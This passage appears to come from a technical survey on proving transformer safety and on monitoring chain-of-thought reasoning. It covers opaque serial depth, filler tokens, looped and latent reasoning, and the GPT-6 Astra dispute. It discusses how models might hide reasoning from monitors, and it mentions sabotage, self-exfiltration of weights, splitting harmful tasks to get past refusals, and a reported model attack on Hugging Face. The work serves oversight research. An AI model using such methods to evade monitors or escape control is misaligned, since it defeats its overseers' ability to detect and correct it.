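Franco and Gershenson's construction also yields a stronger result: a fixed agent for which no algorithm can predict, for every prompt, whether that prompt will lead to the dangerous program. But this agent is easy to prove unsafe, because some prompts clearly lead to that program. The result doesn't rule out a proof that another agent is safe on every prompt.

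Tests alone cannot provide such a proof if the number of inputs is unlimited. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that one successful attack proves a program unsafe, while safety is a claim about every possible attack. They also prove that using AI to propose attacks doesn't remove this asymmetry. A better attacker finds more flaws within its budget, but it will still miss every flaw in infinitely many unsafe programs. A finite proof, if someone finds one, can cover all attacks.

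### Proofs about trained transformers

Researchers have found such proofs for very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward network and about 8,300 weights. The researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible lists without running the model on each one.

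The researchers first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size, and the head copies the number it attends to most. They then proved that, for this architecture, a model that is right on certain lists of at most three different numbers is also right on lists that mix them, which left far fewer cases to check.

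| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check the simpler lists | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2^21 |

The first proof takes about four million times as much compute as the second. However, the second only guarantees an error rate of at most 4.7 percent, which is nearly 60 times the true rate of 0.08 percent.

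The bounds loosen because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. In the real model, small deviations in different matrices mostly don't reinforce each other, but the proof has to assume they do unless there is a known reason why they don't. One of the methods that needed little compute guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 percent. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with more layers. Their theorems also guarantee only average accuracy over random lists, which is weaker than a proof that a model never makes a certain mistake.

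Later work extended the method to other small networks, including ones that combine two elements of a group, such as two permutations of five objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a better explanation of the network led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to proving results about larger models is that people still write the proofs by hand.

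### Models built to be checked

A developer can also change a model to make it easier to verify. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, began with a decoder of about 8,000 weights that chooses the closing quotation mark or bracket that matches an opening one. Each task had 128 possible inputs, few enough to try them all. Somani also used a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists. It proved that the choice never changes when each entry of the model's final internal vector changes by up to 0.01, a range that contains infinitely many cases.

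The next model was about the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Somani replaced softmax and other components that are hard for a solver to handle, which raised the model's prediction loss on web text from 3.13 to 3.21. Attempts to verify the mechanism that training had produced still failed. Somani then replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs and isolated a path of three connections that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark. The solver verified this path on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

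The result covers those prompts and that choice between two tokens. Somani states that the rebuilt path was verified, not the original model, and reports a counterexample outside the chosen prompts. On a nearly identical task with brackets, the path was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads.

Installing a checkable program also doesn't ensure that the model uses it. In the small model, ordinary retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the program, so Somani had to restrict the retraining to prevent new bypasses.

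### Saying what to prove

"Closes a double quotation mark with a double quotation mark" is easy to define over tokens, but "never helps anyone do harm" is not. Franco and Gershenson assume they have been given an example of a dangerous program, because they consider danger partly subjective. A program that harms Bob but not Alice may count as safe for Alice. Amer and colleagues likewise take the set of forbidden outputs as given, and note that enforcing it perfectly would not show that it was the right set.

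A precise rule about single answers can also miss harm that comes from combining several answers. Franco and Gershenson cite experiments in which models refused 88 to 96 percent of harmful tasks. When the experimenters split the tasks into innocent-looking parts and gave each part to a separate session, the models refused only 6 to 17 percent. Every answer could satisfy a rule such as "contains no complete attack program", and the user could still assemble such a program from the pieces.

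Some useful rules, such as "This coding agent never connects to a server outside the approved list", are precise and can be enforced without proving anything about the transformer. No algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will break this rule, but Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce such a rule exactly if it sees every action before it happens and can block it. Here the monitor only has to compare each address with the list. This check doesn't guarantee that what the agent sends to an approved server is harmless.

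## Judge a claim that hard reasoning must be written out

A reasoning model usually writes out its thinking before it acts, so a second AI system can read that text and flag signs of bad intent. A monitor that only compares addresses with a list can't do this, because an address doesn't show why an agent is sending a file. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work.

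Models that misbehave often write about it in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". They may do this from habit, or because some tasks are too hard for them to do without writing. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two explains the cases observed so far, but the difference matters a great deal for oversight. A harmless-looking transcript is weak evidence that a model has no bad plan if the model writes out its plans only from habit, and much better evidence if it can't plan without writing.

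### Five steps from layers to readable plans

The argument from necessity combines theorems with observations about current models.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. A forward pass performs a limited number of operations in sequence. | Theorems |
| 2. Dangerous tasks require more than that. | Intuition and experience with current models |
| 3. In an ordinary transformer, only written tokens carry results from later layers back to earlier ones. | The design of the transformer |
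| 4. A model doing a dangerous task must therefore pass some of its reasoning through the text. | Follows from steps 1 to 3 |
| 5. By default, people can read this text. | Experience with current models |

Step 3 needs care because a decoder keeps vectors from earlier positions. When it writes token 500, layer 41 can read what layer 40 computed at token 10. Layer 40 and the layers below it can't, so any path that information takes without being written out leads up through the layers and ends at the last one. In a model with 96 layers, such a path passes through at most 96 layers, however long the text is. Korbak says in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that the claim is specific to transformers. It can fail for models that repeat their layers or pass vectors back to the start.

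Korbak and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues' theorems for the statement that chain of thought makes a transformer "strictly more powerful". This is true, and because of the time hierarchy theorem, it doesn't depend on a conjecture. But it means only that some problems require written steps, and planning a cyberattack may not be one of them.

A theorem also doesn't guarantee that people can read the text. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be readable because models first learn to predict human writing and then tend to use words as people do. Further training that rewards only correct answers could weaken this tendency. They cite earlier research in which such training made models drift away from legible English. Even legible reasoning may not be truthful.

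### No theorem covers a dangerous plan

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that dangerous tasks need more sequential reasoning than a forward pass provides. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defends this claim for tasks such as secretly starting an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company. It argues that a model can consider many strategies in parallel but may still have to develop one of them step by step. This intuition about planning is plausible but unproven. To prove it, someone would have to define the task mathematically and show that shallow circuits can't do it.

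The nearest result concerns Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. At each step, the planner is in one of several states and chooses an action. Chance determines the next state according to known probabilities. The goal is to find a rule for choosing actions that gives the best average outcome. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that this problem is P-complete, so if TC0 circuits could solve it at every size, TC0 would equal P.

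Suppose an intruder can be in any of 50 situations, from "no access" to "files copied", and each action either succeeds or sets off an alarm with a known probability. To plan ten moves ahead, the planner first finds the best last move for each situation, then uses those results to find the best second-to-last move, and so on. This takes ten rounds, each of which can handle all 50 situations at once. If three layers were enough for one round, a model with 30 layers could plan all ten moves in one pass. Planning 100 moves the same way would take 300 layers. The theorem suggests that no shortcut works for all such problems as they grow, but it doesn't rule out making a ten-move plan, or any other plan of fixed size, in one pass.

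The result also depends on actions having random outcomes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that parallel algorithms solve the problem very fast if each action has only one possible outcome. One can then merge moves in pairs, as with lists of permutations, and plan 1,024 moves in ten rounds. If the planner can't fully observe its state, as a real intruder usually can't, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. This doesn't strengthen the argument for monitoring, because even a transformer that writes polynomially many steps can't solve PSPACE-complete problems of every size unless P = PSPACE. All these results concern finding the best plan in every case, while an intruder needs only one plan that works.

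### Some of the reasoning is not all of it

Even if a task requires written steps, those steps may not reveal the harmful part of the work. Suppose a coding agent writes 5,000 tokens about how to build a payment system and then types "<" where the specification requires "≤". The agent may have needed the text to build the system, but choosing between two symbols doesn't take a long computation. The transcript could contain all the reasoning that had to be written and still give no sign of sabotage. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their argument implies only that some of the relevant reasoning appears in the text.

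They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. But an agent with administrator rights can delete a database with a single command, and the more access people give AI systems, the more harm these systems can do without a plan.

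### Counting the operations between readable steps

"Limited number of operations" is vague, and counting layers isn't much more precise, because it is unclear whether a normalization step counts as a layer or whether attention should count for more than a simple multiplication by weights. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on how layers are counted.

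A system's opaque serial depth depends on which points in its computation people can read, such as the input and each written token. For each readable point, the relevant depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes it from earlier readable points. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths. The number of gates in a circuit may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, because otherwise the circuit could be a giant lookup table.

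A gate can add two numbers, multiply them, pick the larger one, or apply a function to a single number. Adding n numbers therefore takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a transformer's opaque serial depth grows slightly with the length of the text even though the number of layers doesn't change. A TC0 circuit can add n numbers at constant depth because its gates take any number of inputs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Its neurons apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

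| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights (1), add four products (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply by weights (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The neurons in a layer work in parallel, so going from four neurons to 400 would increase the number of rounds needed for the layer's sums from two to nine, not by a factor of 100.

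### The depth of Gemma 3

The same method works for a language model, though the calculation is longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the code of Google's open Gemma 3 models and then checked the results themselves. The total is 4,490 for the smallest model they considered, which has 1 billion weights and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens.

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Depth |
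|---|---|
| Looking up the input token | 19 |
| 22 layers with attention to at most 512 tokens, 169 each | 3,718 |
| 4 layers with attention to the whole text, 181 each | 724 |
| Final normalization and output | 29 |
| Total | 4,490 |

Most of this depth comes from sums. Adding up the 1,152 entries of a vector takes 11 rounds, and the longest path through a layer contains seven such sums. The length of the text matters much less, since doubling it adds only two rounds to each of the four layers that attend to the whole text, or eight in total. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights and 62 layers, has a depth of at most 11,662.

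Because these calculations can take hours, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that reads a model's code and returns a bound on its depth within seconds. It misses some ways of combining operations, so its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28 percent too high. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion weights, about 11 billion of which are active for any given token. Each layer of that model has 64 parallel feed-forward networks, and each token passes through only eight of them. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

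Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models likely have lower depth than ordinary ones. This makes sense because extra experts add weights in parallel. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, because the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B, and the program measured it on 512 tokens instead of 128,000. If all its layers attend to the whole text, an input of 128,000 tokens would add about 450 to its depth by the hand method.

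### Redwood's rule for a readable step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable. Sheffield and colleagues replace this judgement with a rule that one can apply before training begins. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
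- Its later outputs there use only tokens whose meanings come from that first stage of training.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data, such as a code for its internal vectors.

For tokens to count as readable, training must also not adjust them as if they were continuous numbers, by sending error signals back through them from later computation. This condition excludes reasoning in vectors but allows ordinary reinforcement learning, so tokens still count as readable even if reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will remain.

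Their gates are also more powerful. One gate can compute any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns one, and a circuit may have up to 10^26 gates. The small network with depth 9 has only one input and one output, so a single gate could replace it under these rules. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get a depth of 1,954, less than half the earlier figure of 4,490. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules used to calculate it.

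For a standard transformer, they give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. The terms with d and S come mainly from sums over the entries of a vector and over the positions in the text. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is

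60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

Doubling the length of the text would add 60 to this figure, doubling the width would add 240, and doubling the number of layers would add 5,160.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with natural-language CoT whose depth exceeds 17,000, and they would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. Depth has also grown slowly. Among open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights, so doubling depth takes 16 times as many. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it between weights and data as they have in the past, depth will double every three to four years. A switch to reasoning in vectors could increase depth far more in a single step.

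### A limit on what is possible

All these figures are upper bounds on the true depth. Finding the shallowest circuit for a given model is usually intractable, so researchers construct one circuit and count its depth, and a shallower one may exist.

An upper bound on depth also doesn't measure a model's ability. It depends on the model's architecture and not its weights, so an untrained Gemma 3 with random weights has the same bound as the trained model.

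A depth limit of 5,160 also rules out very little. One of Redwood's gates can compose two permutations of five objects, because there are only 120 such permutations and each fits into a 32-bit number. A circuit of depth 18 can therefore compose a list of 256,000 permutations by working in pairs, and a list that long would fill a large context window. Yet the small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on this task mostly did no better than guessing when they had to answer immediately. In practice, a model can need written steps even when a task requires far less depth than the limit allows.

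Some tasks may require thousands of operations in sequence, but this is hard to prove. Whether TC0 = P is still an open question, so every problem in P might have circuits whose depth grows only in proportion to log n. A developer therefore can't say, "Our model has a depth of 5,160, so it can't plan an attack without writing it down." That claim would require a lower bound on the depth needed to plan the attack, and nobody has one.

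What models can do at a fixed depth is changing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models reason better without CoT when their base models have lower perplexity, which means the base models predict text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without CoT. Better training can lower perplexity without adding layers. Developers can also train a model to do in one forward pass several steps that it used to write out. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, this leaves the depth unchanged, although less of the reasoning then appears in the text.

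*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, the institute found that earlier models working without written steps could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra, whose architecture may also have changed, solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

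### Where the measures go wrong

A model's reasoning can be hard to follow even when every step is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which revises a whole draft at once instead of writing one token after another. Its draft might change from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", and neither draft shows why the answer changed. Such a model could have the same opaque serial depth as an ordinary transformer and still be much harder to follow.

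Measuring a model's depth by the shallowest circuit can also be misleading. A circuit that stores many answers might be shallower than the computation the model performs, so the model's depth would look low even though it reasons through many hidden steps. The limit on circuit size rules out complete lookup tables, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that there may be other such cases. For practical decisions, they suggest counting only circuits that experts consider natural.

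The depth figure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide, as it does for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model. Each of its 61 layers repeatedly normalizes small tables of numbers, which adds 200 to the depth per layer, or 12,200 in total. These operations take in only 16 numbers at a time and use no learned weights, so they can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition. They find Kimi-K3's greater depth somewhat concerning because it comes from a variant of attention that carries information from token to token in a hidden state.

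Their measure also misses some hidden communication. If agents that already reason at length in vectors began exchanging vectors instead of text, the depth might hardly change, but far more computation would be hidden. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total number of operations that a group of models performs without any readable step in between.

### Comparing one model with another

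Depth figures are more useful for comparing architectures than for showing that a particular model must write out its plans. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to have outside evaluators verify the figures. It suggests stating each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both calculated by the same method.

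The ratio between two models' depths depends less on the choice of gates than the depths themselves do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds make Gemma 3 27B 2.6 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B. Redwood's formula gives depths less than half as large, about 5,330 and 1,980, but a similar ratio of 2.7. If a company reported that its new model was 50 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B, outsiders would know that something fundamental had changed, even if the architecture were secret.

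Finding out whether a model needs to write out its reasoning requires testing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to evade a monitor while completing tasks they could do well only with CoT. Redwood Research wants companies to measure what their models can do without CoT. A poor score is hard to interpret, because the model may not have used its full ability. Redwood Research therefore recommends first training the model on similar tasks, though Sheffield and colleagues note that heavy training could give it new abilities.

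## Check for computation that is never written: filler tokens, loops and latent reasoning

Some systems compute more than an ordinary transformer does without writing more readable text. Filler tokens let a model compute at more positions in parallel. Loops, latent reasoning and text diffusion let it perform more operations in sequence. This can greatly increase its opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of operations between readable steps.

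### Filler tokens add room but hardly any depth

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) placed a row of dots between a problem and its answer. In one problem, the model is given a list of short digit strings and must decide whether the list contains three strings whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. The strings 15, 75 and 20 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 5 + 0 both end in 0.

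Dots help because the model can process a different pair of strings at each one. In one layer, it adds the two strings at every dot. In the next, it checks at every dot whether a third string brings the sum to zero, and at the final position it then checks whether any dot had a match. A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs, which the model can process at the same time using 66 dots. A four-layer model solved the task perfectly with dots but did badly without them, even after five times as many training steps.

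The models learned this method only when the training data also contained chains that wrote out the sums of the pairs in a fixed order. They didn't learn to use the dots from chains in which each step depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

Later models do gain from filler tokens. Greenblatt (December 2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats...*, tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems that they had to answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right without filler and 51 percent when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. Dots, Latin placeholder text and stating the problem five times worked about as well. With a budget of 12,000 tokens for written reasoning, the same model got 90.6 percent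 right, so filler provided only a small part of the gain from written reasoning.

Greenblatt also tested models on randomly generated arithmetic problems.

| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and the results don't show whether filler tokens help with anything else. Claude 3 Opus was the first model with a measurable gain, so the ability existed long before Greenblatt reported it.

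Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers, log precision and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof uses the fact that a logical formula can describe any TC0 problem. The formula has a fixed number k of variables, each standing for an input position, and may contain phrases such as "there is a position" and "for most pairs of positions". For an input of length n, n^k filler tokens let the model give every combination of positions its own token. Each layer then evaluates a larger piece of the formula for all combinations at once. The construction needs attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

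London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use one filler token for each gate and each wire of a circuit, so that two transformer layers carry out one layer of gates. They also proved that, if the model may differ for each input length, constant-precision transformers can solve every problem in AC0 with filler tokens but only some of them without. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity with filler tokens but appeared unable to learn it without them.

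Filler tokens don't remove the limit on sequential steps. A transformer with filler still can't compose sequences of permutations of five objects at every length unless TC0 = NC1. Filler also barely changes the transformer's opaque serial depth, because doubling the text's length adds only one operation per layer in Redwood's formula.

Even at low depth, a model could therefore do a lot of computation that its text doesn't show. For example, it could compare many options in parallel while writing text that mentions none of them. The text wouldn't have to look like filler, since repeating the problem statement worked as well as dots.

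### Loops multiply the layers

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka describes several published looped transformers, which run some of their layers more than once per token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, sends every token through the same 22 layers twice. Another is Huginn, a 2025 research model that repeats only the middle four of its eight layers.

| Model | Layers stored | Passes through the repeated layers | Layers run per token |
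|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn | 8 | up to 64 | up to 260 |

Opaque serial depth counts every pass, so a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice has about the same depth as an ordinary 64-layer model. A forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), repeats the argument that neither model is inherently harder to monitor. But a developer may be able to increase the number of loops after training. Huginn, for example, rarely made 64 passes during training but could use them effectively in tests.

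Merrill and Sabharwal also determined exactly what loops add to a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens. Their result uses the classes TC^1, TC^2 and so on, where TC^d contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve with depth proportional to (log n)^d. The second column ignores constant factors.

| Passes through the repeated layers | Passes for 1,024 tokens | Problems solved |
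|---|---|---|
| A constant number | The same at every length | Exactly TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Exactly TC1, which includes connectivity and all context-free languages |
| Proportional to (log n)² | 100 | Exactly TC2 |
| Up to any fixed power of log n | | Exactly NC |

The proof translates every problem in TC^d into one task, evaluating a given circuit on a given input. Filler alone lets the model make simple translations, because these are in TC0. With about log n passes, the model can also decide graph connectivity, which is enough for every translation that an ordinary computer can make in logarithmic space. The model then uses further passes to evaluate the circuit one level of gates at a time.

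NC is the class of problems that many processors working together can solve very quickly. Most theorists expect it to be smaller than P. If it is, these looped models can't solve P-complete problems, such as planning with uncertain outcomes, at every size, while a transformer that writes polynomially many steps can. This limit concerns growth with input length. For 1,024 tokens, (log n)³ is 1,000, so at that size the theorem hardly distinguishes a looped model from one that writes a token for every input token.

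### Comparing latent and written reasoning

Looping is one form of latent reasoning, in which a model passes on intermediate results as vectors. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain-of-Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that latent reasoning and chain-of-thought reasoning can each do things the other can't.

Latent reasoning takes fewer steps than written reasoning when parts of a computation can run in parallel. For example, merging a list of 1,024 permutations in pairs takes 1,023 merges in ten rounds. A model that writes one result per token needs 1,023 tokens, while a looped model can do each round in one loop and finish in ten. In general, the number of tokens grows with the total number of operations, while the number of loops grows with the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before.

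Suppose a looped model and a CoT model may each take a number of steps proportional to (log n)^k. If the looped model's width can grow polynomially, it can solve every problem in TC^k, while CoT can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). The CoT bound follows from splitting the chain into blocks of about log n tokens. A transformer that writes only log n tokens stays inside TC0, so each block is a TC0 computation, and stacking (log n)^(k−1) blocks gives a circuit for TC^(k−1). Loops are therefore strictly more powerful for the same number of steps, provided that the two classes differ, as most theorists expect. But each loop may do far more parallel work than writing one token does.

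CoT has the advantage when a task needs randomness. A model that samples its tokens at random can run randomized algorithms, which can estimate some quantities that are too hard to calculate exactly, such as the number of true-or-false settings that satisfy a long formula like "(a and b) or (not a and c) or ...". Xu and Sato prove, under a complexity assumption, that CoT can approximately sample certain complicated structures that loops can't. But their looped model makes no random choices, and a looped language model that also samples its tokens would have both advantages.

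### How much a loop can remember

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) compares models by the information they can carry from one step to the next. A compressed loop updates only a small, fixed set of vectors and rereads the input as needed. A full loop updates a vector at every position, as most looped language models do. With chain of thought, the written tokens carry the information, so the memory grows as the model writes.

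A compressed loop with s vectors of d numbers, each stored in p bits, can store s·d·p bits. An ordinary computer can simulate it by storing these bits, rereading the input and counting the loops. Simulating more loops takes more time but hardly any extra memory. If the state grows only like a power of log n, the loop can't solve P-complete problems of every size, even with polynomially many passes, whereas CoT of polynomial length can. The limit on the loop assumes that some problems in P need more memory than any power of log n, which is widely believed but unproved.

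Working out a circuit's output is a P-complete problem. Many later gates may need an early gate's result, so a solver may have to store many results at once. A model using chain of thought (CoT) can write down each gate's result and look it up later, while a compressed loop eventually runs out of space to store the results.

It may not run out at realistic sizes. The table is based on vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

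| System | Memory carried forward |
|---|---|
| Compressed loop with 8 vectors | 524,288 bits |
| CoT of 10,000 tokens | About 166,000 bits |
| Full loop over 10,000 positions | About 655 million bits |

Here even the compressed loop carries more than three times as much information as 10,000 written tokens. Zhang's theorem also doesn't limit full loops in the same way, so it gives no reason to expect a looped language model to have to write down its hard reasoning.

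### Fewer tokens for the same computation

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) shows how loops can shorten the visible part of a computation. The original transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing out a long series of steps. In the looped version, each pass through the layers carries out one of these steps, and the model writes a token only once every L passes. If L is 10, a chain of 10,000 tokens shrinks to 1,000, and nine out of ten intermediate states never appear in the text. The length of the chain therefore no longer indicates how many sequential steps the model performed.

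The construction assumes that the input is already stored in the model's memory in the right arrangement, and its tokens encode machine states rather than words. Zhou and Lu present the consequences for real models as conjectures and suspect the method would be hard to learn for large L because ordinary training gives the model no feedback on the steps it skips.

In all these loops, the model still writes a token after a limited number of passes. The "full-bandwidth" transformer, a design from August 2026, removes this limit. According to Raschka, it combines each new token with the last internal vector from the previous position and feeds the result back into the first layer. The model still writes text, but the vector also carries unwritten information from one position to the next.

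Sheffield and colleagues consider scaled-up versions of this design especially concerning because hidden computation could then continue through the whole context window. In Redwood's example of a 60-layer model, one forward pass has a depth of 5,160 operations. At that depth, a hidden chain across 10,000 tokens could exceed 50 million operations.

It isn't yet clear what trained models do with such a connection. In experiments with a model of 1 billion weights, the connection shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. Raschka notes that the experiments didn't show whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful.

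### Text diffusion: 1.1 or 28.6 times the depth

Google's DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model adapted from the ordinary model Gemma 4 26B A4B. It starts with a block of random tokens and can revise the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. The vector is an average over the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. If the model splits the probability between "cat" and "dog", the vector can represent both, while the text shows only one of them or an unrelated random token.

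Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds on its opaque serial depth for a text of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate steps count as readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they don't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about 8 to 10 times as deep as Gemma 4.

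To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted what the vectors could carry. In one test they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and in another only tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent. Neither restriction lowered the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. In answers to 800 user prompts, most of the tokens kept by the 3 percent threshold were identical or similar in meaning to the final token at that position or a nearby one. The vectors thus seem to carry mainly guesses about the text, which supports the lower figure.

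The two published ways of deciding what is readable may still give different depths for this model. Engels and colleagues test the trained model. Sheffield and colleagues use a rule that applies before training and does not count mixtures of several tokens' vectors as readable, so it would probably give the higher figure. A company that reports a single depth for a diffusion model should therefore state which steps it counted as readable.

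Later tokens in a draft can also influence earlier ones, and Engels and colleagues found initial evidence that DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons out of order. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 in tests of how much a monitor can learn from the final text. Engels and colleagues warn that these findings depend on how Google built and trained this model, and that heavy reinforcement learning, for example, could make a future model's vectors much harder to interpret.

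### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. The report alarmed people who rely on CoT monitoring. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that investigators had recently needed models' written reasoning to reconstruct how several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

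Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph of its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that CoT monitoring was becoming more fragile, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. On September 3, the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

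Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company limits its use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops, but points out that OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed it. Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary transformer with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4.

A looped transformer can write a chain of thought, as Raschka explains, and the loops only give it more computation before each token. Astra is a reasoning model and writes such chains. Kahn's article also says that the final answer is the only natural-language output of a looped transformer, which isn't true in general.

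Doubling a model's depth can still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without CoT. By that estimate, twice as many layers would lengthen them about sixfold. According to the post, the number is uncertain and extra loops would probably help less than extra layers. The post also quotes Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the theorems on doubly-efficient debate. He asked experts in circuit complexity about limiting a circuit's depth, and they agreed that it achieves little unless the limit is very low.

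### Could Astra's depth grow with its output?

In the statement, Pachocki doesn't specify whether "depth" means the depth for one token or a whole answer. The distinction hardly matters in an ordinary transformer, because information that stays in vectors can only move up through the layers. Baert argues in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) that it could matter a great deal in a looped model.

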